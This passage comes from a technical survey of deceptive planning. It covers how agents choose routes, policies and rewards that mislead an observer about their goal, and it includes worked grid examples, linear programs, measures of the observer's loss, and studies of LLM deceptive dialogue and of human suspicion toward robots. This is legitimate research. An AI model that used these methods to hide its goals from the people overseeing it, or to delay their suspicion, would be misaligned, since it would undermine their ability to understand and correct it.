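| Leaning towards the decoy | 245.6 | 9 | 90 | 90 | 72 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Pruned search | 248.7 | 6,800 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Most of the extra distance comes from going to the tipping point, which adds about 29 to the average route length. Staying deceptive all the way there adds only another 3.5. The two heuristics that need less computation save almost no distance, and they expose the true goal on roughly a quarter to a third of routes from the halfway mark on. Some of their routes become deceptive again just before the radius, so those routes are only weakly deceptive.

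The pruned search was slow because the program recalculated the observer's belief at each location it considered. Storing the beliefs in advance would remove most of the difference.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the pruned search excludes truthful places by construction and the recogniser that checked the routes ranks goals in nearly the same way as the one used to plan them. The experiment gives a good estimate of how much extra travel it takes to deceive this observer, but it does not test whether the routes would deceive any other.

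*Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) argues that a planner who aims only for a late last deceptive point cannot limit the length of the route. It instead gives each place a deception value, based on simulation, dissimulation or a weighted combination of the two, and finds the route with the highest distance-weighted total within a fixed limit on length. This favours a longer stretch of deception over a later last deceptive point. On a small map, the route that maximised dissimulation circled near the start and was no longer deceptive over its last two fifths. In 50 larger problems, 86 per cent of the simulation routes were deceptive at the final checkpoint, compared with 56 per cent of the dissimulation routes and 92 per cent of the combined ones. The poor result for dissimulation is consistent with a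 weakness of entropy, which can be high even when the true goal is the most probable one.

### Hiding without a false belief

An agent that climbs column 0 does not give the observer a false belief about its goal. The moves fit T and D equally well, so the observer thinks the two are equally likely. Masters and Sardina still call each of these steps deceptive. Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, call them truthful. They argue that an observer who correctly believes the true goal is one of several may be confused but is not deceived.

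Philosophers have had the same dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines it similarly and distinguishes it from withholding information. Chisholm and Feehan defended a wider definition that includes what they called negative deception, which is making someone lose a true belief or keeping them from acquiring one. The usual objection is that lacking a true belief is different from holding a false one, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga.

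The traditional definition counts the straight climb as keeping a secret and a detour to the left as deception. Researchers who call the whole subject privacy protection blur this distinction by treating deception as secrecy. A convoy that sends an assassin to the wrong address, for example, does more than keep its destination private.

Probabilities make the distinction harder to draw. Suppose an observer with five candidate goals gives the true one a probability of 0.15, one decoy 0.25 and the other three 0.20 each. Masters and Sardina would call this simulation, because a decoy is more probable than the true goal. But an observer who gives the decoy a probability of only 0.25 hardly believes that the agent is going there. A definition based on false belief would need a threshold, such as a decoy probability above 0.5, and none of these definitions gives one.

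The choice of word doesn't change which route protects the agent best, but it can reverse the score that a route receives.

### Counting wasted actions

Price and colleagues wanted a measure that works for any planning problem and does not depend on a particular observer. They call an action truthful if it is the first action of some optimal plan from the current state to the true goal, and deceptive otherwise. They then calculate three numbers:

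- deceptive quantity = deceptive actions / all actions
- deception cost = (cost of the plan − cost of an optimal plan) / cost of the plan
- deception score = deceptive quantity / deception cost, or 0 if the plan costs no more than an optimal one.

On the grid, an agent that goes two columns left, then up, then right takes 14 steps. Only the two steps to the left are deceptive, because every later step lies on a shortest route to the goal from the agent's position at that point. The deceptive quantity is 2/14, the deception cost is 4/14, and the score is their ratio, 0.5. If the agent goes four columns left, the score is (4/18) / (8/18), which is also 0.5. Any detour on an open grid scores 0.5, because each wasted step takes one extra step to undo, so the score can't help a planner choose between detours. The straight climb scores 0, even though it hides the goal in the fewest steps.

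Their own tests point to the same problem. They ran twelve planning methods and a baseline on ten problems in each of three settings: moving around a grid with locked cells, stacking blocks, and delivering parcels by truck and aeroplane. They then ran two recognition programs on the plans and measured how much of each plan passed with the true goal not ranked first. Shortest plans on the grid all scored 0, yet one recogniser failed to rank the true goal first for an average of 72 per cent of their length. The other, which also tracked the intermediate steps that each goal requires, failed for 31 per cent.

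In the parcel problems, the highest score, 0.85, went to plans that passed through a state roughly midway between the true goal and another goal. On average, the two recognisers failed to rank the true goal first for 69 and 54 per cent of the length of these plans. Plans that went to a decoy first scored only 0.72, but the recognisers failed for 90 and 91 per cent of their length. These decoy plans had an average cost of 21.3, compared with 16 for the midway plans and 13.7 for optimal ones. The score measures how many wasted actions the agent gets for its extra cost, not how well it hides its goal.

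### Measuring the observer's loss

Another approach is to ask what the observer loses. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, study a speaker who tells a listener about a house for sale, after which the listener decides whether to view it. They define deception by regret:

regret = E[ listener's reward when acting on its prior beliefs ] − E[ listener's reward when acting on its beliefs after hearing the speaker ].

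Regret is the reward the listener would have received without the conversation minus the reward it received with it, and the speaker was deceptive if regret is positive. The paper's printed equation subtracts in the opposite order, which would classify helpful speakers as deceptive, but the paper's explanation makes the intended order clear. The reward can be the outcome of the listener's decision (task regret) or the accuracy of its beliefs (belief regret).

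The definition also applies to moves. Suppose the observer of the grid can guard only one goal, and that stopping the agent is worth 10 at T but only 1 at D. With equal priors, the observer guards T because its expected value is 5, compared with 0.5 for D. With α = 1, an agent that moves to column −1 lowers the probability of T to 0.12. Guarding T is then worth 1.2 and guarding D 0.88, so the observer still guards T and catches the agent. This is strong simulation by Masters and Sardina's measure, at 0.76, but the task regret is zero. One column further left, the probability of T is 0.02 and the observer switches to D. The regret rises to 10, while simulation rises only to 0.96. A planner that scores only beliefs would therefore give little weight to the step that determines whether the agent gets through.

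The measures also disagree about the straight climb. If the observer has to commit while the agent is still in column 0, its belief is the same as its prior, so it does exactly as well as if it had seen nothing. The regret is zero, although Masters and Sardina call every step deceptive. They cite Hespanha's remark that an observer who does not know what to believe must decide as if it had made no observations, and they describe this as the aim of dissimulation, so dissimulation that succeeds is neutral under the regret definition.

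Abdulhai and colleagues compared their definition with the judgement of 50 people, who rated how deceptive the speaker was in conversations about a house, about nutrition and between colleagues. Belief regret correlated more strongly with the ratings than task regret did in all three settings (0.67 against 0.34 for the house, 0.25 against 0.17 for nutrition and 0.37 against 0.26 for the colleagues). A combination of the two had the highest correlations, at 0.70, 0.37 and 0.48. People seem to care about both, but more about whether the listener ends up with false beliefs than about whether those beliefs make it worse off.

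*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study of conversations between language models, measures how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth at the end than at the start. This measure correlated with human ratings at 0.788. A simpler measure, which the study also calls deceptive regret, is the size of the change in belief regardless of direction, and it correlated at 0.738. On the grid, a step to the left and a step to the right both change the probability of T by 0.38, so they would be equally deceptive by the simpler measure, although the step to the right reveals the goal.

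None of these numbers depends on what the agent intended. If a wall that the observer doesn't know about forces the agent to go left, the observer's regret may be just as large as if the agent had planned to mislead it. Many philosophers would not call the forced move deception. A planner that runs the observer's inference in order to keep the observer wrong does intend that result, but an outsider can't tell this from the regret alone.

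### Measures taken from human observers

Unlike the route measures so far, those in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) involve human observers. Thirty people watched videos of robots and delivery vehicles, and could press one button when the behaviour seemed suspicious and then another to stop the agent. This gives three measures: how many steps the agent takes before the viewer becomes suspicious, how far it is from the dangerous goal at that point, and how long the suspicion lasts before the viewer stops it.

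Some agents went straight to a dangerous goal. Others kept a dangerous goal and a safe one about equally probable, a strategy called obfuscation. A third group made repeated detours towards random places, and a fourth loitered near the dangerous goal, at about the radius of maximum probability.

| Behaviour | Viewers who became suspicious | Steps before suspicion | Distance from the goal at that moment |
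|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the dangerous goal | 92% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Repeated detours | 88% | 30.2 | 11.6 |
| Loitering | 87% | 22.3 | 14.6 |

The detours delayed people's suspicion by about six steps more than obfuscation did, but brought the agent no closer to its goal. The results varied widely, and the difference in steps was not quite statistically significant. After becoming suspicious, viewers took longest to intervene when the agent loitered, waiting 8.2 actions on average, compared with 2.5 when it went straight to the goal.

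Most viewers became suspicious whichever way the agent approached a dangerous goal. But the researchers had told them that some of the robots might have been manipulated into stealing boxes or sabotaging a hospital, and that the robots knew someone was watching.

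## Weighing the observer's belief against task reward

A deception measure ranks routes by how well they mislead the observer, but the planner must still decide how much task reward to give up for deception.

### Rewards that depend on belief

Ornik and Topcu include the observer's belief in the agent's reward. The agent collects a nominal reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s when there is no observer, and a belief-induced reward L(s,B,a) when there is an observer with belief B. They do not require R and L to be related in any particular way. A simple choice is L(s,B,a) = R(s,a) + h(B), where h scores the belief alone, but the belief can also change the task reward.

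In the bank-robbery example, the police always believe that exactly one of three banks is the robbers' target. The robbers receive a reward of 10 for every step they spend at their true goal while the police believe the target is another bank, −10 for every step there while the police are right, and 0 elsewhere. At each step, the police keep their belief with a probability of 0.9. Otherwise, they pick at random among the banks that the robbers' last move brought closer, including any bank where the robbers are standing.

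Robbers who take the shortest route to their target bank and stay there do as badly as possible in the long run, because the police eventually identify the bank and the average reward falls towards −10 per step. The optimal deceptive policy averages about 3.9. Under this policy, the robbers stay at the bank until the police catch on, head for another until the police believe that one is the target, and then return. This keeps working because these police do not remember earlier rounds. Ornik and Topcu found that barring the robbers from one of the two false goals hardly changed the average, but barring them from both lowered it considerably.

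To find such a policy, the planner treats each pair of a state and a belief as a single, larger state. This gives an ordinary MDP as long as the observer's next belief depends only on its current belief and the agent's latest move. The drawback is that there can be a very large number of pairs. In another of Ornik and Topcu's examples, an agent moves under camouflage on a 5-by-5 grid and the observer's belief is the cell where it thinks the agent is, so there are 25 × 25 = 625 pairs. When beliefs are probabilities, there are infinitely many of them. Suppose a planner for the running example considers 63 cells, in nine columns and seven rows, and rounds every probability to the nearest hundredth. Two candidate goals then give 101 possible beliefs and 6,363 pairs, while five give about 4.6 million beliefs and 290 million pairs.

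The planner avoids all of this if the observer follows the cost-difference rule. The observer's belief then depends only on the current cell, so 63 states are enough for any number of goals.

### What the agent may not know about the observer

Ornik and Topcu consider three kinds of ignorance about the observer. They turn each into a known type of planning problem and try all three on the robber example.

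- **What the observer thinks.** The agent cannot see B, so the planner keeps a probability for each possible belief and maximises the average reward over them. If the agent knows the initial belief and the updates involve no chance, it can calculate B at every step and loses nothing. The police in the example do change their minds by chance. An approximate policy for this case earned clearly less than one with full knowledge, but far more than the honest policy.
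- **How the observer thinks.** The agent does not know the rule by which B changes. The planner chooses the policy with the best result under the worst rule in some range. The robbers assumed that the police reconsider with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 at each step, when the true value was 0.1, and averaged about 3.5 instead of 3.9.
- **What the observer does.** The agent does not know how a belief changes its reward. The planner replaces each uncertain reward with its lowest possible value and then plans as usual. The robbers assumed a payoff between 1 and 20 for fooling the police, when it was really 10, and again averaged about 3.5.

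The losses from not knowing the rule or the payoff are small partly because the example is simple. Whatever the exact numbers, the robbers do best to stay until the police catch on, leave, and come back. The agent could also learn during the task, since a reward of −10 at the bank shows that the police have guessed right, but these planners did not use this information.

### Observer-aware decision processes

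*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) defines a closely related model, the observer-aware MDP. Its reward also depends on the observer's belief, which assigns a probability to each possible "type" of agent, where a type might be the agent's goal. The observer can form this belief from the agent's whole history, whereas Ornik and Topcu's method needs a finite set of beliefs and an observer who updates step by step.

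The same model covers agents rewarded for being understood. A driverless car that gets more reward when a pedestrian believes the car has seen them will brake early. An agent that gets more reward when the observer is uncertain will hide its goal, but Miura and Zilberstein point out that it can do this by doing nothing. On the grid, an agent that never leaves the start keeps the probability of T at 0.5, so the reward also has to depend on the task.

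Planning is hard when rewards can depend on the whole history. Value iteration over states fails because the same state can earn different rewards after different histories. For an observer who uses Bayes' rule and a fixed number of steps, Miura and Zilberstein prove that deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is PSPACE-complete. The problem is therefore among the hardest that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. Their exact search failed to solve some small maze and driving problems within 60 minutes and 2 gigabytes of memory. A search based on random sampling improved on the task-only policy in every problem but one, where that policy was already optimal. These problems rewarded clarity rather than deception, but the difficulty comes from the dependence on history, which deceptive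 planning shares unless the observer's belief depends only on the current state.

### Four ways to combine the aims

The most direct way is a weighted sum. Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, write the reward as

λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × belief reward,

with λ between 0 and 1. For an agent that hides its goal, the belief reward can be the entropy of the observer's belief. If λ is strictly between 0 and 1, the best policy is efficient: no other policy does better on one aim without doing worse on the other. But nothing limits how badly it does on either. Suppose the agent on the grid pays 1 per step and earns 1.1 times the observer's probability for D at every step, with α = 1. Two columns to the left it gains 0.08 per step, so it does better the longer it shuffles up and down there, and it never goes to T. Savas and colleagues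 rule this out by requiring the agent to reach its goal with the highest achievable probability, and use a discount to control the length of the trip.

A planner can instead set a floor on task reward and maximise deception above it. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) takes this approach. The floor limits how much reward the planner loses to deception on average, though a single run may still fall below it. However, the planner will give up all the reward the floor allows, even when the last part adds almost nothing to the deception. With a limit of 16 steps on the grid, a planner that maximises the observer's highest belief in D goes three columns left, although two would mislead the observer nearly as well.

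Chirra and colleagues show that a policy which maximises deception subject to the floor also maximises a weighted sum for some weight, so their algorithm can adjust the weight until the policy meets the floor. But the weight alone does not always determine the policy. If trips on the grid are allowed to average 13 steps, the agent should take the 12-step detour half the time and the 14-step detour the other half. At the corresponding weight both detours are equally good, so maximising the weighted sum does not require an equal mix.

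The opposite approach is to require a certain amount of deception and maximise task reward. This guarantees the deception if the observer behaves as modelled, but there may be no policy that meets the requirement. On the grid, for example, every route makes T the most probable goal at some point, which is why Masters and Sardina's pruned search applies its rule only up to the radius of maximum probability. A slightly stricter requirement can also make the detour much longer. The agent needs 2 extra steps to push the probability of T down to 0.12 at some point, but 4 to push it down to 0.11. Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model instead restricts the actions, discarding some before it compares the rest, so that the agent keeps making progress.

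A regularising term is a weighted addition to the objective that pushes the agent's behaviour, or the observer's prediction, towards or away from some reference. With this term, the planning problem always has a solution if the task does, and one can sometimes prove a limit on the lost reward. The term does not guarantee that the observer will be wrong, so the user has to find a suitable weight by trial and error.

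Cao and colleagues note that belief-induced rewards typically have to be designed by hand. They multiply the reward for reaching the true goal, T, by 1 minus the probability the observer gives T, and add a weighted regularising penalty for predictions that differ from an even split. The size of the goal reward takes the place of a weight on the scaled term. If reaching T is worth 100 steps, lowering its probability from 0.5 to 0.12 is worth 38 steps. If reaching T is worth 10 steps, the same change is worth 3.8. With only two goals, the two terms also conflict once the observer favours the decoy, because lowering the probability of T further below one half increases both the scaled reward and the penalty.

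### What a detour is worth on the grid

Weights are hard to choose because a belief is a number between 0 and 1, while task reward comes in steps, minutes or money. Suppose the planner decides that one unit of false belief is worth w steps and counts the highest probability the observer ever gives to D. With α = 1, the detours compare as follows:

| Columns towards D | Total steps | Highest belief in D | Gain from the last column | Last column pays if w is above |
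|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.50 | – | – |
| 1 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.998 | 0.016 | 129 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.9997 | 0.002 | 936 |

The gains shrink so quickly that the weight doesn't need to be precise. Any value from about 20 to 129 produces the same two-column detour.

The thresholds depend on the observer, though. If the observer expects less efficient behaviour, with α = 5, detours to the four columns become worthwhile at weights above about 20, 22, 25 and 32, respectively. The planner then takes no detour at a weight of 20 and goes all the way to column −4 at a weight of 32. A weight chosen by watching the planner against one observer could produce very different behaviour against another.

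The example also relies on counting only the peak belief. An MDP adds up rewards step by step, so to reward the peak, a planner has to store the highest belief so far as part of the state. If it rewards belief at every step instead, it has the same problem as the agent that shuffles up and down for ever.

The planner can measure the observer's belief in steps by predicting how the observer would act on it. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, the observer can place one obstacle and chooses the one that it expects to lengthen the agent's trip most. The planner can then score a belief by how long the trip to the true goal would be with the obstacle that the observer would choose under that belief. On the grid, suppose the observer can build a barrier at either goal that adds 10 steps to a trip there. If the agent is in column 0 when the observer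 chooses, the observer has to guess, and the barrier adds 5 steps to the agent's trip on average. If the agent is one column to the left, the observer blocks D, and the barrier adds no steps. Moving one column left therefore saves 5 steps on average for a detour of 2, and moving a second column left saves nothing more, so the planner can choose without a value for w.

In the paper's tests, planners that scored only beliefs sometimes made long detours towards goals where the observer could not interfere. Planners that scored the obstacles tended to have shorter trips when the observer acted at a moment that mattered, such as between steps 19 and 30 on one map, but results were mixed when it acted at other times. Someone must still set the method's discount factor, and lower values produce longer, more deceptive routes. The planner must also know which obstacles the observer can place, so the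 method cannot help an agent that does not know what the observer does with its belief.

### Deceiving an observer who infers the reward

An observer may not have a list of goals at all. With inverse reinforcement learning, it watches many runs and estimates the reward function that would explain them. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, use regularising terms against such an observer. They describe a policy by its occupancy x(s,a), the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The total reward is then Σ r(s,a) x(s,a). They define three kinds of deception, each with a weight β:

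- Diversionary deception leads the observer to any false conclusion. The planner adds β Σ (x − x*)² to the total reward, where x* is the occupancy of the best honest policy, so it gains by behaving differently from that policy.
- Targeted deception leads the observer to a chosen false conclusion. The planner subtracts β Σ (x − x_target)², where x_target is behaviour that would suggest the chosen decoy.
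- Equivocal deception makes a real goal and a decoy look equally likely. The planner subtracts β times the squared difference between the visits to each.

In earlier work, Kim and colleagues required equal visits to the real goal and the decoy. This requirement can leave the planner with no solution, so they later replaced it with a penalty.

They also prove a limit on the lost reward. For diversionary deception the argument is short. The deceptive policy, with occupancy x_d, must score at least as well on its own objective as the honest policy, for which the added term is zero. Any reward it gives up must therefore be covered by that term:

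lost reward ≤ β Σ (x_d − x*)² ≤ β ( Σ x*² + 1/(1 − γ)² ).

The second step holds because occupancies are never negative and their squares add up to at most 1/(1 − γ)². The limit is proportional to β, so a user who will accept a certain loss can calculate a safe β in advance, but the limit can be very loose. If γ is 0.95 and the honest policy earns 10 per step, its discounted total is 200. With β = 0.3, the 1/(1 − γ)² part alone allows a loss of 120, or 60 per cent. For equivocal deception, the limit is β times the squared difference in visits under the honest policy, which is zero if that policy already visits both equally.

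These limits concern only the cost, so Kim and colleagues simulated a network with one real machine and three decoys to find which values of β deceive an observer. Each machine is normal, targeted, exploited or breached, and at each step the defender can wait, defend it or reset it. The real machine earns 10 per step, minus 3 if exploited or 4 if breached, and defending it subtracts 5. The attacker watches the network, estimates the rewards with one of three inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, and assumes the machine that seems most important is the real one.

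| Deception | Weight β | Effect on all three algorithms | Share of the best honest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 0.3 | Some decoy looks more important than the real machine | 97.39% |
| Targeted | 0.2 | The chosen decoy looks more important than the real machine | 98.69% |
| Equivocal | 300 | The real machine and the chosen decoy look about equally important | 98.30% |

The weights have the same problem of scale. Equivocal deception needed a β at least a thousand times larger than the other kinds did, so a value that works for one kind doesn't indicate what will work for another.

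A loss of less than 3 per cent is small compared with the 15 per cent of extra distance that Masters and Sardina's fully deceptive routes needed. This is mainly because Kim and colleagues set every reward and cost of a decoy at 1 per cent of the real machine's, so the cost of defending a decoy is 0.05 instead of 5. Defending all three decoys at every step would use only about 1.5 per cent of the network's reward when every machine is normal. The real machine can also keep working while the decoys mislead the attacker. A vehicle has to do both jobs itself, so it must later make up any steps it takes towards a decoy.

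The percentages also measure different things. Kim and colleagues divide the loss by a total that includes 10 units of income per step, while Masters and Sardina divide the extra distance by the length of the trip. If Masters and Sardina's agent earned 1,000 for arriving and lost 1 per unit of distance, the same detours would reduce its net reward by about 4 per cent. The network result shows that deception can sacrifice little reward when the decoys are separate and matter little to the task, but it does not show that better planning would make the loss from a detour on a map as small.

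### Noise and randomness as alternatives

A simpler way to protect a reward function is to add random noise while computing the policy. Such methods come from differential privacy, which limits how much a result can reveal about the data behind it. Chirra and colleagues argue that these methods give a poor trade-off between privacy and reward. When they added noise to the Q-function in a small maze called Four Rooms, the reward varied so much between five runs that it was hard to find a good noise level. The user also cannot set a minimum reward, and has to find a suitable noise level by trial and error.

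They also question what the noise protects. The privacy guarantee makes it hard to distinguish reward functions with similar values. But these functions may rank all policies in the same order, and the order is often what the observer wants. For example, a poacher watching forest rangers on patrol needs to know which areas they value most, and gains little from knowing the exact values.

Another option is to act as randomly as possible while keeping the reward above a floor. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists maximising a policy's entropy as a common way to implement dissimulation. Chirra and colleagues prove that this reveals how the reward function ranks policies whenever the floor is higher than the reward of completely random behaviour. The most random policy above the floor is the one a maximum-entropy observer expects from an agent with the same reward function, up to a scale factor.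 An observer who knows how often the agent takes each action in each state can therefore infer a reward function that ranks policies the same way. In their tests, ten observed runs were usually enough to recover a reward function whose best policy did almost as well on the real task as the optimal policy.

Chirra and colleagues' method rewards the agent for behaving unlike the optimal policy, subject to the same kind of floor on task reward. The better of its two versions hid the reward function only slightly better than noise did. In Four Rooms, the correlation between the true rewards and the ones the observer recovered was 0.03, compared with 0.09 for noise. On randomly generated problems, it was 0.30, compared with 0.31 for noise. The other version did worse than noise in all three environments used for the comparison. Noise hid the reward function about as well as deliberate deception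 in these tests, so the main argument against it is that it reduces task reward by an unpredictable amount.

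## Computing a deceptive policy by linear programming

The planner of Savas and colleagues considers only policies that reach the true goal with the highest achievable probability and picks the most deceptive of these, rather than trading task reward against deception. Because the observer's belief depends only on the start and the current state, the planner can assign each state a fixed penalty for what it reveals. The most deceptive policy is then the one that reaches the goal with the lowest total penalty.

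### A cost for each state

For exaggeration, the cost of being in state s is

f(s) = 1 + P(true goal) − max P(decoy),

where the probabilities are the observer's beliefs when the agent is in s. The cost is 0 if the observer is certain that the agent is heading for a decoy, and 2 if it is certain of the true goal. Apart from the 1, this is Masters and Sardina's measure of simulation with the sign reversed. The 1 keeps the cost from becoming negative. Without it, an agent could lower its total for ever by shuffling about near a decoy.

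For ambiguity, the cost adds up the differences between the goals' probabilities:

f(s) = Σ Σ | P(G) − P(G′) |,

where both sums run over all candidate goals. It is 0 when the observer thinks all goals equally likely. Both costs are also 0 at the goals themselves.

With only two goals, the exaggeration cost is 2P(T) and the ambiguity cost is 2|P(T) − P(D)|. On the grid, with α = 1 and shortest distances as values, every cell in a column has the same cost:

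| Column | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.96 | 1.995 | 1.999 |
| Ambiguity | 1.999 | 1.99 | 1.93 | 1.52 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.93 | 1.99 | 1.999 |

The ambiguity cost has the same weakness as entropy, because it ignores which goal is the true one.

The planner can also make distant states cheaper. It multiplies f(s) by a discount:

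g(s) = γₐ^Tmin(s) × f(s),

where γₐ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1, and Tmin(s) is the smallest number of steps in which the agent could get from the start to s. With γₐ = 0.8, a cell ten steps from the start costs about 11 per cent of its original amount. The discount depends on the distance to the state and not on when the agent arrives, so each state still has one fixed cost and the agent gains nothing by arriving late. With γₐ = 1 there is no discount.

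### What the routes cost on the grid

The agent's total cost is the sum of the costs of the cells it occupies before it reaches T, including the start. If it turns right at once, the start costs 1, the next three cells cost 5.72 together, and six cells in column 4 cost almost 2 each, for a total of 18.72. If it goes up first, seven cells in column 0 cost 1 each and the last three cells cost 5.72 together, for a total of 12.72. Both paths take 10 steps.

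| Route to T | Steps | Exaggeration cost | Best route if the step limit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then up | 10 | 18.72 | – |
| Up, then right | 10 | 12.72 | 10 or 11 |
| One column left, up, then right | 12 | 9.39 | 12 or 13 |
| Two columns left, up, then right | 14 | 8.45 | 14 or 15 |
| Three columns left, up, then right | 16 | 8.30 | 16 or 17 |
| Four columns left, up to the cell below D, then round it to T | 18 | 8.29 | 18 or more |

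A deadline therefore determines the route without any weight on belief. As with a floor on task reward, the planner uses the whole allowance. Raising the limit from 10 steps to 12 lowers the cost by 3.33, while raising it from 16 to 18 lowers it by less than 0.02. No route has a cost below 7.72, because the total always includes the start, the three cells between column 0 and T, and, if the agent has made a detour, one more cell in column 0.

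The straight climb has the lowest ambiguity cost, at 5.44. Turning right at once gives 17.43, and a detour of one column gives 16.10 because the observer then strongly favours D.

### The linear program

On this grid, an ordinary shortest-path search could find these routes. Savas and colleagues use linear programming because it also handles moves with uncertain results and limits on the agent's behaviour.

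The unknowns are the numbers x(s,a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during the whole trip. These are occupancies like those that Kim and colleagues use, except that later visits count in full. The planner leaves out the goals and any state from which the agent can't reach a goal. For the remaining states, it solves:

minimise Σ g(s) x(s,a)

subject to

- Σₐ x(s,a) − Σ P(s′,a,s) x(s′,a) = β(s) for every state s
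- Σ x(s,a) P(s,a,true goal) = Rmax
- x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The objective is the expected total cost of the trip, since each visit to a state adds that state's cost.

The flow constraint keeps the visits consistent with the dynamics. The first sum is the expected number of times the agent leaves s, and the second, over all states s′ and actions a, is the expected number of times it enters s from another state or stays there. The difference β(s) is 1 at the start, where the agent begins without having entered, and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the agent tries once to move up from (0,0), and the wind carries it right with probability 0.1. It then enters (0,1) an expected 0.9 times and (1,0) an expected 0.1 times, and must leave each cell as often as it enters.

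The last equation requires the agent to reach its true goal with probability Rmax, the highest probability that any policy can achieve. The planner finds Rmax beforehand by value iteration. On the grid it is 1. If a drone crossing a dangerous area could arrive with probability at most 0.95, the planner would reject a policy that arrived with probability 0.94, however deceptive it was. The equation also keeps the agent out of D, because an agent can't leave a decoy, so any chance of entering one would lower the probability of reaching T.

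The program is linear because every expression in it is a sum of unknowns multiplied by constants. If the observer remembered the agent's route, a cell would have no single cost, and the planner would need the much larger set of states used in Ornik and Topcu's general method. With fixed costs, a grid of nine columns and seven rows needs only 244 unknowns and 62 equations. Adding another candidate goal changes the costs but hardly changes the size of the program.

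### Why there is a second program

The solution may include unnecessary steps in zero-cost states, since these don't change the total cost that the linear program minimizes. Under the ambiguity cost, the states in column 0 have zero cost, so an agent that climbs this column incurs a total cost of 5.44 whether it goes directly or takes 20 extra steps moving up and down on the way.

Savas and colleagues therefore solve a second linear program. It minimises the expected number of steps, Σ x(s,a), under the same constraints, and also requires the cost to equal v*, the lowest cost the first program found. On the grid, this removes the 20 extra steps.

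The second program only chooses among policies that are equally deceptive. It doesn't trade deception for fewer steps, so without a deadline it returns the 18-step route, with a cost of 8.29, rather than the 16-step route, with a cost of 8.30. A user who prefers the shorter route must set a deadline or allow a cost slightly above v*.

### Reading off the policy

To turn the solution into a policy, the planner divides the expected number of times the agent takes each action in a state by the expected number of visits to that state:

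π(s,a) = x(s,a) / Σ x(s,a′).

Kim and colleagues use the same correspondence between occupancies and policies to add constraints to the planning problem. For example, a user can limit the average trip on the grid to 13 steps by adding Σ x(s,a) ≤ 13. The solution is again an equal mix of the 12-step and 14-step detours, at an average cost of 8.92. Both detours start with a move left to (−1,0), where the solution has x(up) = 0.5 and x(left) = 0.5. The agent visits this cell once, so the policy is to choose up or left with equal probability. In every other cell on the two routes, the agent always takes the same action.

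The division is impossible in a state the agent never expects to visit, so Savas and colleagues give every action there the same probability. This does no harm if the modeled dynamics are right, but if they are wrong and the agent ends up in such a state, the policy gives it no useful instructions.

### What the efficiency parameter does

A more tolerant observer can make the agent's detour longer or remove it altogether. On the grid, with a cost of 1 per step and no discount, the best routes under exaggeration are:

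| α | Best route | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | One column left | 12 |
| 1 | To the edge of D | 18 |
| 3 | To the edge of D | 18 |
| 5 | Straight up | 10 |

With α = 0.1, the observer gives T almost no probability as soon as the agent is one column to the left. Going further would lower the cost by less than a ten-millionth, which is within a solver's rounding error. With α = 1, the observer still gives T some probability after one column, so the agent goes further. With α = 5, the observer still gives T a probability of 0.17 in column −4, and no detour misleads it enough to make up for the additional cells.

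The last result depends on the planner minimising total cost. Every extra step adds to the total, even a step that misleads the observer. With α = 5, the straight climb costs 11.11 and the full detour 12.36, so the planner climbs straight up. A planner that minimised the average cost per step would take the detour, where the average is 0.69 instead of 1.11. Because of this lower average, an observer asked at a random moment during the detour would be more likely to be wrong.

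Savas and colleagues found the same rise and fall on a small map with obstacles and a step cost of 10. When α was at most 1, the exaggerating agent only avoided the cells on shortest routes to its true goal, since a perfectly efficient agent would never leave them. It moved closer to the decoy at α = 5 and 6, and took a shortest route at α = 20. Under ambiguity, an agent facing a strict observer stayed level between the goals for as long as it could without leaving the shortest routes. At α = 8, it could leave them and stay level longer.

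### What the discount does

A lower γₐ encourages longer trips because it makes the penalty for visiting distant cells small. In Savas and colleagues' map test with α = 6, the agent went all the way to the decoy once γₐ fell from 1 to 0.8, reproducing the simple strategy of going to a decoy first. In the ambiguity test with α = 8, lowering γₐ to 0.8 and then 0.7 made the agent stay level between the goals for longer.

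On the grid, with α = 5 and γₐ = 0.8, the total cost is 4.64 for the straight climb and 4.15 for the detour to the edge of D, so the detour is now the better route. Most of its additional cells are far from the start, so discounting lowers their cost. It also lowers the cost of the cells next to T, and the last cell before T counts for only 13 per cent of its original cost. The planner therefore gives little weight to exposure at the end of the trip, when an observer setting a trap may be most dangerous.

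### A method that improves the path step by step

Savas and colleagues compared their planner with an earlier method from robotics. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, plan smooth movements for a robot, such as an arm that reaches for one of two bottles. They use a very similar observer, who judges each goal by how efficient the movement would be for it. The robot's path should minimise

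∫ P(true goal | start, position at time t) dt,

the observer's belief in the true goal added up over the whole movement. For ambiguity, they minimise the difference between the probabilities of the two goals instead.

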